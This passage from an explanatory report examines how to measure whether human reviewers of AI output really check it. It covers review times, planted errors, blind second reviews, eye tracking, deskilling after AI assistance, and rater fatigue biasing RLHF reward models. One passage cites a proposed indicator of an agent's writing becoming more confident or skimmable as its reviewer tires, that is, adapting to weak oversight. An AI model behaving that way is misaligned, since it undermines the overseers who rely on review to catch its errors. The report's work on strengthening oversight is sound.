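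*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of 6 or 9 minutes. Doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the 6-minute group and 36.6% of the 9-minute group. Among less experienced doctors, the rates were 23.5% and 36.8%. On average, doctors detected adenomas in one more patient for about every half hour of extra inspection. The Hospitalist reports that doctors in another randomised trial in China also missed a smaller share of adenomas when they took 9 minutes.

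These results are compatible with Sawhney's. The trial compared two groups whose target times differed by 3 minutes, whereas the 7-minute rule affected only about a third of examinations, some of which may already have lasted almost 7 minutes. How doctors spent the extra time probably mattered too. A timer that runs throughout the withdrawal, or a target for each segment, spreads the time over the whole bowel, but a doctor can meet a rule about total time by lingering at the end.

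Extra time can therefore improve detection, but requiring reviewers to record more of it may not. An organisation that wants longer reviews of AI-written reports might copy the target for each segment, for example by asking for separate time on the calculations and the references. Reviewers who do not know what to look for could still waste that time, as many participants did when they tested AI-written code without examining the relevant risk.

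### How finding an error lengthens a review

Ordinary records can exaggerate the benefit of taking longer. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, divided 31,780 colonoscopies performed in 2025 into four equal groups by withdrawal time. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of examinations in the shortest group and 36.5% in the longest. But the recorded time included removing any growths, so finding an adenoma made an examination longer.

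To separate the two, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's average time only in examinations where the doctor found no polyp and took no tissue sample. They then compared that average with how often the doctor found adenomas across all their patients.

| | Adenomas found, shortest quarter | Adenomas found, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations sorted by recorded time | 7.7% | 36.5% |
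| Doctors sorted by average time when they found nothing | 14.6% | 23.6% |

The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 9. Each extra minute was associated with finding an adenoma in about 1.5 more patients per hundred, with a smaller benefit after about 7 minutes. Even doctors who took the same time differed widely in how many adenomas they found. American guidelines raised the recommended average from 6 to 8 minutes in 2024, but only 20 of the 107 doctors in this analysis reached that average.

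Records of human reviews of AI work have the same flaw. An engineer who finds a wrong discount rule has to explain it, ask for a correction and perhaps check the new version, so a review that catches an error takes longer than one that misses it.

An organisation could reduce the problem by comparing reviewers' times only on items they approved without changes. This would leave out time spent on explanations and repairs, although some of the approved items will contain missed errors. It would also need to give reviewers a similar mix of work. In the colonoscopy study, patients who had tested positive for blood in their stool had longer examinations and more adenomas than people who came for routine screening.

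### Too fast to have read it

A very short review time can prove that a reviewer did not examine a document, though a long one cannot settle whether they did. Examining a document requires reading the parts that matter, which takes time.

In 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. At an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute, 1.2 seconds is enough to read about five words. All 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time.

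Cigna disputes the criticism. The Hospitalist reports that the company says it uses technology to verify coding. Cigna has also said that these checks happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. If a claim only requires checking that a procedure code matches an approved diagnosis code, software could do that correctly in far less than a second. The 1.2-second review time therefore shows that doctors did not examine patients' individual circumstances, but not how many of the denials were wrong.

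Regulators, lawmakers and patients asked whether the practice was legal. Two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that it had broken state insurance rules by failing to carry out a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025, the court dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

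In May 2023, a committee of the House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned, or about 16% of all refusals. These figures are better evidence of mistakes than review times are, but they concern a different kind of decision from the PxDx denials. They also leave out wrong refusals that nobody appealed.

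An average can also hide how people worked. A doctor who signed a batch of 50 claims after looking at the list for a minute would average 1.2 seconds per claim. A group in which most doctors clicked instantly and a few read carefully could have the same average. Anyone looking for unread items needs the time for each item, or at least for each batch.

A reviewer's reading speed gives a simple minimum:

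minimum time = words the reviewer has to read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

A very fast reader, at 400 words a minute, needs at least 3 minutes to read a 1,200-word AI report. Someone who approves it after 40 seconds can have read at most 267 words, or 22% of it. But if the report follows a familiar template in which only one paragraph changes each week, reading that paragraph may be enough. So the minimum review time should be based on the material the reviewer needs to read, which can be much shorter than the full item.

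### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational testing has a more developed method for detecting answers that came too quickly. When a test has no consequences for students, some of them click through questions without trying. Researchers call this rapid guessing. They set a minimum time for each question and treat anything faster as a guess. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response time effort:

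response time effort = questions answered at or above the minimum time ÷ all questions

A student who answers 36 of 40 questions at a plausible speed scores 0.9. The score shows how often the student appears to have tried, not whether the answers were right.

Researchers set the minimum in several ways. Some use the same minimum for every question, such as 3 seconds. Others look at a graph of response times, which may have one peak for guesses and another for real attempts, and place the minimum between them. In 2012, Wise and Lingling Ma described a minimum of 10% of the average time that students take on a question, capped at 10 seconds. For a question that takes 60 seconds on average, any answer given in under 6 seconds would count as a guess.

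Setting the limit too high labels quick, knowledgeable students as guessers, while setting it too low misses slower guessing. Researchers can check the limit by looking at the accuracy of the answers below it, which on questions with four options should be about 25% if they are guesses. If students get 60% of them right, many of those students must have been answering properly.

The same check would fail for most AI review. If 5% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time. Fast approvals would therefore look very accurate, so the organisation would have to count how many known errors the reviewer approved that quickly. Basing the limit on the reviewers' own average is also risky. If most of them already click through permission prompts in two seconds, 10% of the average is a fifth of a second, and almost nobody will fall below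 it.

Response time effort identifies only the most careless reviews. Someone can wait 20 seconds before guessing, or read every word of a report without comparing any figures with their sources, so a time above the minimum should not count as evidence of depth.

### Time that does not grow with the item

Review times can be more informative when compared with the material reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two warning signs: review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and review time that does not increase as an agent's operations become more complex.

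The table shows why it helps to compare review time with report length. Two imaginary reviewers check the same four AI-written reports, and both average 3.75 minutes per report.

| Length of report | Dana's time | Eli's time | Eli's implied reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 1 min | 3.75 min | 53 words a minute |
| 400 words | 2 min | 3.75 min | 107 words a minute |
| 800 words | 4 min | 3.75 min | 213 words a minute |
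| 1,600 words | 8 min | 3.75 min | 427 words a minute |

Dana's times are consistent with reading everything at 200 words a minute. Eli may have read the shorter reports carefully, but he probably skimmed the longest one. Neither his average time nor a three-minute minimum per report would show this.

Even so, review time that does not grow with length is only a reason to look more closely. Eli may always check the same ten figures, which takes as long in a short report as in a long one, and if those figures are the ones that matter, his review could be deeper than Dana's. Complexity is also harder to measure than length. A three-line change to a tax calculation may deserve more time than 300 lines of test data, so a manager who expected time to follow the number of lines would misjudge a reviewer who rightly spent longer on the tax change.

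A fall in review time is just as ambiguous. In the drift-diffusion model, Anna's average time would drop from 0.76 to 0.60 if practice raised her drift rate from 1 to 1.5, and her accuracy would rise from 88% to 95%. Her time would drop by the same amount if her drift rate stayed at 1 and she settled for slightly less evidence, but her accuracy would fall to 85%. Real experts can improve as they speed up, as the English mammogram readers did within a batch.

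Mitchell and colleagues' first warning sign is inconclusive because, if nearly all items are sound, the approval rate would probably stay almost the same whether or not reviewers had become less careful. The sign is more useful when the work has just become harder, for example after a switch to an unfamiliar type of code or an update to the AI model, because there are then fewer innocent explanations for faster reviews.

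Time can also show whether a careful review was possible at all. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing the median review time with the decision window, the time available before a decision must be made. If a competent reviewer needs three minutes to judge a proposed change to a firewall and an attack allows only 30 seconds, individual approval cannot work. Ghanem suggests instead that someone set limits in advance on what the system may do by itself, then check a sample of its actions afterwards.

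For this comparison, an organisation should first measure how long competent reviewers need when nobody is rushing them. An overloaded team's median review time may fall well within the window only because its members have stopped reading. Ghanem also recommends tracking the queue's length and testing whether reviewers catch known faults, which helps to distinguish an efficient team from a careless one.

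### Idle time and gaming

All of these uses depend on knowing how long people spent reviewing, but the software usually measures something simpler, such as how long an item was open. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of nine items and leaves a tenth open during a 30-minute meeting, their average is 3.3 minutes per item, while their median is still 20 seconds. Reporting the median works when interruptions are occasional, but not when people routinely open a dozen items at once and work through them in turn.

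Some organisations could stop the clock after a minute without typing, scrolling or mouse movement. This would exclude the meeting from the recorded time, but also some of the best reviewing. A person checking whether a total is right may stare at the same page for three minutes, or do the calculation on paper. An engineer may test a change in another program, which the review tool records as idle time or not at all. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* adds that interruptions, templates and checklists can all affect radiology reporting, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in errors to speed.

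Timing errors can also go unnoticed for months. In the 2025 colonoscopy records, software normally detected when the doctor reached the far end of the bowel and began to withdraw the camera. In 2,173 examinations it could not confirm this, and the recorded withdrawal time was usually close to the length of the whole procedure. The median withdrawal time was 12.25 minutes in those examinations and 6.62 in the others, although the procedures lasted equally long overall. A supervisor relying on the raw times would have concluded that doctors inspected the bowel for almost twice as long when the software failed.

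More detailed logs can show what a person was doing during the recorded time. The ACR Bulletin, published by the American College of Radiology, cites a 2020 report of a $2 million settlement after a radiologist's subpoenaed keystrokes showed lax reading. Records of keystrokes and scrolling can show that someone never reached most of the images, which total time cannot show because an untouched scan can stay open as long as a carefully examined one.

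Reviewers who know they are being timed can also change their recorded times without reviewing any differently. If a tool disables the "approve" button for two minutes, reviews will last at least two minutes, but some people will spend that time reading email. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target. They also note that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, which would give reviewers more reason to manipulate their times.

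If many reviews end just after the minimum review time, reviewers may be waiting for the timer to run out. Suppose reviews took anywhere from 30 seconds to 10 minutes before a two-minute minimum was introduced, and half of them now last between 120 and 125 seconds. The rule has probably added more waiting than reading. But reviewers who know about this check can easily hide the pattern by waiting a random number of extra seconds.

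Output targets can conflict with minimum review times. A reviewer who must complete 60 items an hour cannot also spend two minutes on each, so they have to break one of the rules or open several items at once. If they open several at once, the log could show 60 two-minute reviews in an hour, although the reviewer had an average of only one minute for each item.

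## Measuring depth with planted errors and traces of checking

An organisation can plant known faults among real items and count how many a reviewer catches, something approval rates and review times don't measure. Anthropic did this with one permission prompt per tester, and many airports do it all the time.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Real bombs and guns almost never appear in the X-ray images of luggage that airport screeners check. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate on these added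 weapons falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they can resume work.

Screeners catch most of these projected threats, about 80% to 90% in earlier studies and 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. These rates show how well screeners find real threats only if the projected ones are as hard to find. To check this, the researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the ratings implied that about 34% of projected threats looked unrealistic. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or to float at an angle above a flat laptop. Others looked convincing but showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of the problems were in images of trays of loose items, where 65% of the images had a problem, compared with 8% when the weapon was in a bag.

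Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the recorded hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real weapon. Some screeners may even learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Comparisons between screeners seem more trustworthy, because those who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. But that test also uses staged threats, so it can't show how many real threats they would find.

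### Running a programme

A company that reviews AI-written reports or code could copy the method, but it would first need realistic faults. A good source is the AI's own past mistakes, especially those that a reviewer approved and somebody discovered later. A fault that a manager types into a fluent report may stand out by its style, much like the floating weapon. A collection of past mistakes is also biased, because it includes only those that somebody noticed.

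The planted faults should vary in difficulty. If reviewers catch 98% of them, the score has almost no room to rise and reveals little about harder errors. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, found that airport screeners' performance differed greatly between types of threat, and that home-made bombs were among the hardest to detect. An airport can grade each weapon image by how often screeners miss it. Riz à Porta and colleagues did this with an average of about 376 showings per weapon. A company with much less data could estimate difficulty by asking several experts to look for each fault before using it.

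Unless faults are graded by difficulty, a change in their mix can look like a change in the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones every month. In a month with 15 easy faults and 5 hard ones, they would catch 16 out of 20 on average, or 80%. In a month with 5 easy faults and 15 hard ones, they would catch 12, or 60%.

The faults also have to be unpredictable. The company could give every item the same small chance, say 2%, of containing one. If it planted one fault each morning, a reviewer who found it early could relax for the rest of the morning. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted faults. Where altering a real item would be dangerous, the company can add a separate faulty item, as Evans and colleagues did when they added old mammograms to a clinic's normal work.

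The log should record whether the reviewer identified each planted fault. Rejecting a report for another reason, such as an awkward title, doesn't count as a catch. The log should also record false alarms, which are harder to count. A report without a planted fault may still contain a real one, so a second person has to check a sample of the rejected reports before counting those rejections as false alarms.

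A planted fault must not cause harm if the reviewer approves it. The software should never run a planted command or merge a planted code change, and a rating of a planted answer should never enter the training data. Once the reviewer has decided, the system should reveal the fault and return the original item for review. People who find one fault sometimes stop searching and miss a second, so even a reviewer who caught the planted fault may not have read the rest.

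The company should tell reviewers about the programme before it starts, and tell them the result after each planted fault. If they missed it, they need to see the evidence that would have revealed it. A monthly score of 70% doesn't show reviewers what they overlook, such as a pricing table they never open.

### How much twenty planted errors can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Their observed hit rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so they could be missing about half of all errors or only about one in seven.

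Detecting a change takes many more. If the true hit rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 comes from two common choices. The test would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing had changed, and would detect a real change of this size 80% of the time.

| True fall in hit rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
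|---|---|
| From 80% to 50% | about 36 |
| From 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 |

These numbers are valid only if each planted error is a separate piece of evidence. Showing reviewers the same wrong discount rule 80 times would mostly measure how well they notice that rule.

Judging individuals on small samples can also be unfair. If 30 reviewers all have a true hit rate of 80% and each see 20 planted errors a month, on average about one of them will score 60% or lower each month through bad luck. A company that retrained everyone who scored that low would keep retraining people who were no worse than their colleagues.

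Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. One miss is weak evidence that any of these is needed. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of errors when fresh and 40% when tired, and is equally likely to be fresh or tired. After one miss, the chance that they are tired rises from 50% to 67%, and after two in a row to 80%. A break takes little time, so offering one after a single miss may still be sensible, but retraining takes longer and needs better evidence.

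### Planting enough errors changes the work

If 2% of items carried a planted error, a reviewer who checks 50 items a day would see about one a day. Collecting enough for one period would take 80 working days, nearly four months. Planting errors in 10% of items would shorten this to 16 days but could change how well the reviewer works.

If 1% of the AI's real outputs contain an error, planting errors in another 10% makes errors about eleven times as common. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets ten times as common in a search for tools, the miss rate fell from 30% to 16%. If reviewers responded the same way, the measured miss rate would be 16%, although they would miss 30% of errors if none were planted.

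Airports want this effect because it makes screeners more alert. If a programme runs permanently and reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, they should catch more of the real ones too, and the measured hit rate reflects their usual work. A company that plants errors for one month a year would learn only how its reviewers perform in that month. Either way, reviewers will probably raise more false alarms.

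The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of error the company plants, since people can miss a rare kind of target even when other kinds are common.

Pooling results across a team allows a lower planting rate. If twenty reviewers each see four planted errors, the team sees 80, which is enough to detect a large fall in its overall detection rate but not to identify which reviewers have become worse.

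### Separating fatigue from learning

A reviewer's hit rate can change because they are tired at the end of a session, because they have learned from experience, or because the errors have become harder. A statistical model can separate these causes if the data allow it. A simple version is

log-odds of a catch = baseline + reviewer + (b × position) + (c × day) − (d × difficulty)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of a catch divided by the chance of a miss, so a hit rate of 80% gives ln(80/20), or 1.39. Analysts use it because it keeps every predicted hit rate between 0% and 100%. Position is how many items the person has already reviewed in the session, so b measures the decline within a session. Day counts working days since the programme began, so c captures slower changes such as learning or growing complacency. The reviewer term accounts for some people being consistently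 better than others.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a hit rate of 80%, b is −0.01 and c is 0.005. For planted errors of the same difficulty, the model predicts these hit rates:

| | First item of the session | After 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 80% | 60% |
| After 60 working days | 84% | 67% |

A manager who compared monthly averages would see the reviewer improving but miss that their work still gets much worse during every session.

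The company has to present items in random order for b to measure fatigue. If difficult reports tend to arrive late in the day, the effect of their difficulty can look like fatigue, just as the order of cases complicated the study of parole judges. If careful reviewers stop earlier than careless ones, careless reviewers will handle most of the late items. The company can avoid this by setting session lengths in advance. Fitting the same model to false alarms helps to show whether reviewers have become less able to recognise errors or only want more evidence before rejecting an item.

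A fixed pool of planted errors helps a company compare reviewers' depth before and after the AI changes, because the planted errors stay equally difficult while the AI's own errors become rarer or subtler. But reviewers will eventually recognise errors they have seen before, so the company has to retire old ones and introduce new ones gradually, with enough overlap to compare their difficulty. If it updates the AI for every team in the same week, it can't separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything else that changed that week. Updating the AI a month later for some teams would give it a comparison.

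### Unaided skill after months with AI

The best-known study of change over months is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen, and from then on the tool was active on some dates and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards.

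The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of 27.6 years. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after Budzyń and colleagues accounted for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

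Critics have offered several other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

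The season also changed, from autumn to winter. All four centres introduced the tool within three weeks of each other, so there was no centre without it for comparison. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after using AI and treats the result as an early signal.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The letter argues that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous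 trials.

A newer Norwegian trial did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found growths less often in later examinations without AI.

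| Doctors | Before AI | Later, without AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Pedersen: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Pedersen: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people work without the tool again. The Norwegian intervals are also wide. Their lower limits, for both groups of doctors, correspond to a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

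The inexperienced doctors' results show why a model needs a term for each reviewer. Their overall detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, yet the odds ratio is almost exactly 1. Three of the seven, all with low detection rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. Doctors with higher rates did most of the examinations in that phase, which raised the overall rate. If each doctor counts equally, the average fell slightly, from 31.8% to 30.1%.

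The inexperienced doctors may also have improved with practice, since their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and this improvement could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reported better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors, too few to tell whether the training or differences between the doctors explained the results.

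If an organisation's reviewers always work with the AI's suggestions on screen, a loss of unaided skill won't appear in its records until the AI fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI as separate indicators. The organisation could measure unaided performance by having reviewers check a small random sample of items, some with planted errors, while the AI's assessment is hidden.

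### Where people looked

When a reviewer misses a planted error, recordings of their eye movements can sometimes narrow down the reason. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for small lung nodules. The radiologists never looked directly at about 30% of the nodules they missed, and glanced at another 25% too briefly to recognise them. They looked at the remaining 45% for long enough to recognise them, but still didn't report them.

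Someone who never looked at the nodule needs a better search pattern or more time, while someone who looked and dismissed it may need training or a lower threshold for reporting. The study was small, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but researchers have used the same approach in other fields. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that used eye movements to find out how, when and why people miss threats in luggage.

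Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, because people notice some things at the edge of their vision and can stare at a spot while thinking about something else. Researchers also have to choose how long a look must last to count as enough for recognition, often about a second, and a different threshold would reclassify some misses.

Changes in gaze are harder still to interpret when AI is involved. In the same exchange of letters about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance during colonoscopy when an AI tool was marking growths. They infer that doctors wait for the tool's markings instead of searching. That is plausible, particularly because the doctors also mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. But the doctors could also have been searching more efficiently, so the shorter distance alone doesn't prove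 that they searched less thoroughly.

For long documents, gaze data is most useful for showing what a reviewer never saw. A reviewer who never looked at the source of a figure can't have checked the figure against it, but one who did look may still not have made the comparison.

### Evidence opened and tests run

A company can make a similar distinction without eye trackers by noting in advance which evidence would reveal each planted error. If the error is a wrong discount rule for Portugal, that evidence might be the Portuguese price list. The log can then show whether the reviewer opened the list, and their decision shows whether they recognised the mismatch.

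Opening the right file is reasonable evidence of depth. A count of files opened or tests run would be less informative, because a reviewer who opens many files may simply be lost. Reviewers can also check a lot without examining the risk that matters, as many of the programmers did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

Tests are easier to judge than file views because the company can run them again. If a reviewer's tests pass on a version of the code with a planted defect, they could not have revealed that defect. Programmers already evaluate automatic tests this way, which they call mutation testing. A failing test doesn't prove that the reviewer noticed the defect, however, because some of the programmers produced output that exposed the defect and didn't see what it meant.

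Evidence-seeking has the same flaw as review time, because a reviewer who notices something odd will open more files to investigate. One way to avoid this is to measure how much relevant evidence reviewers open on sound items, then check whether those who open more also catch more of the planted errors in the same sessions.

### Recording a judgement first

Mitchell et al. and Ghanem both recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Both cite earlier experiments in which such interventions reduced over-reliance on AI. The record also shows whether a reviewer's error came from a lack of skill or from automation bias.

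Suppose a company plants 40 wrong AI answers. Before seeing them, reviewers give the right answer in 30 cases and a wrong one in 10. After seeing the AI's answers, they abandon 6 of their right answers, so their final score is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The first 10 errors came from a lack of knowledge or effort, and the other 6 came from deferring to the AI.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's works well when a person can do the task from the same evidence, as a radiologist can with a scan. A reviewer can't write their own version of a 500-line code change before reading it, but they could record which files they expect it to affect, or what the total should be for a customer who gets a full refund. Reviewers can also enter a first answer carelessly, so having one on record doesn't prove that they thought about it.

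Written reasons are weaker evidence. Somebody can verify a reason such as "the total on page 12 matches the March invoice", but not "looks fine". Reviewers can also reuse the same sentences or ask an AI system to write them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" to encourage critical thinking. Reviewers who give good answers may also catch more errors, but a company would have to test this with planted errors before using the answers to measure depth.

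### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person examines the same item without knowing the first reviewer's decision, since they might otherwise go along with it. Unlike planting errors, this measures how reviewers handle the AI's own errors.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a hit rate of 75%. If that rate applies to all errors, the total is

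30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors, so the estimate is that both missed about 4.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. They seldom do, because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. If reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, the estimated total is too low. If the true total in the example were 60, the first reviewer's hit rate would be 50%, not 75%.

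Second reviews also take a lot of time when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a company would have to review 1,000 outputs twice to learn about 10 errors. Planted errors provide more information per hour of review, but they are less realistic.

A company can use each method to check the other. Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio, ρ, which in effect is

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors ÷ miss rate on planted errors

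If a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but 40% of the AI's own errors of the same kind, the ratio ρ is 2. The planted errors may be too easy. The reviewer may also tend to overlook the same errors as the AI, perhaps because they read its explanation before looking at the code. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer might be good at spotting the AI's memory faults but poor at spotting its mistakes about who may access what.

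### Indicators that still need testing

Some of the measures proposed in 2026 rest on little or no direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues identify two as their own new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of tiredness, which might mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Both ideas are reasonable, but a link between tiredness and style could have an innocent cause, such as agents writing shorter summaries late in a project because less is left to explain.

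Their suggestion to track how override rates change with fatigue is better supported, since it draws on research into doctors who ignore repeated computer alerts. Its use with AI agents is still a proposal, and a falling override rate could also mean that the agent has improved.

Ghanem says his article reports no new experiment. He predicts that a human reviewer's ρ will be higher when the reviewer sees the AI's verdict before making a judgement rather than after. Earlier studies of over-reliance support this indirectly. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the verdict before or after judging, then compare how many of the AI's errors they missed. His other indicators include how often reviewers disagree with the AI before seeing its verdict, and how their catch rate on planted errors changes over time. The catch rate measures detection directly, but interpreting the disagreement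 rate requires knowing the AI's error rate, since frequent disagreement could mean that the reviewers are wrong.

### Surveillance and targets

All of these methods involve watching people work, and Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance the risks of such surveillance against its benefits. Some methods are much more intrusive than others. An eye tracker or keystroke log records a person all day, including when they are upset or distracted by something private. A planted error reveals only what someone did with a single item, although it involves deceiving them for a few minutes.

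Telling reviewers in advance about planted errors removes much of the deception, and an employer can reduce the intrusion by collecting detailed traces only around those errors and deleting them soon afterwards. Reporting results only for whole teams would protect individuals, but then nobody could identify a reviewer who needs help. Airports instead score each screener and can take someone off the job for a low hit rate. Individual scoring is easier to defend when a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people than when the result of a mistake is a memo that needs correcting.

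A low score may not be the reviewer's fault. If the whole team misses more errors in the last hour of long sessions, shorter sessions are a better response than warnings. Reviewers are also more likely to accept the programme if its results sometimes lead to a lighter workload.

Goodhart's law is a serious problem for most traces of checking. A reviewer can open every file without reading any, or run tests that were unlikely to fail. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, because the obvious way to catch more is to check better. But reviewers can still reject anything doubtful, learn what planted errors look like, or warn their colleagues about the ones they have seen. Logging false alarms exposes excessive rejection. To counter learning and warnings, Ghanem advises keeping the set of planted errors secret and changing it regularly.

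Blind second reviews can show whether such precautions are working. Suppose reviewers at first miss 30% of planted errors and 30% of the AI's own. A year later they miss 10% of planted errors but still 30% of the AI's own, so ρ has risen from 1 to 3. If the AI's errors haven't become harder to spot, the reviewers have probably become better at finding planted errors without becoming better at reviewing.

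## Tired and hurried raters in model training

A rater who picks the wrong chatbot answer can do wider damage than a reviewer who approves a bad command. The reviewer lets one mistake through, but developers use the rater's choice to train the AI, so the mistake may carry over into answers that nobody has rated.

### From a comparison to a training signal

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace a rater's choice between two answers through this method. Developers first train a separate model, the reward model, to predict such choices by scoring each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

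The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A half the time, the two scores are equal. If they prefer A 90% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(90/10), or 2.2.

Suppose careful raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time and don't care about length, but in 30% of comparisons, raters are too tired or hurried to read the answers. In those comparisons, they might choose at random or take the longer answer because it looks more thorough.

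| | All choices careful | 30% random | 30% for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer against long wrong one: share choosing the correct one | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Score advantage of the correct answer | 2.20 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| Short and long answers, equally correct: share choosing the long one | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Score advantage of the long answer | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

When raters choose at random, the signal weakens, but the correct answer still scores higher and length doesn't raise the score. With enough ratings, developers can measure the correct answer's smaller advantage accurately. When raters choose the longer answer by reflex, they train the reward model to score longer answers higher, and collecting more ratings reinforces that bias. If they did this in more than about 44% of comparisons, the long wrong answer would score higher than the short correct one.

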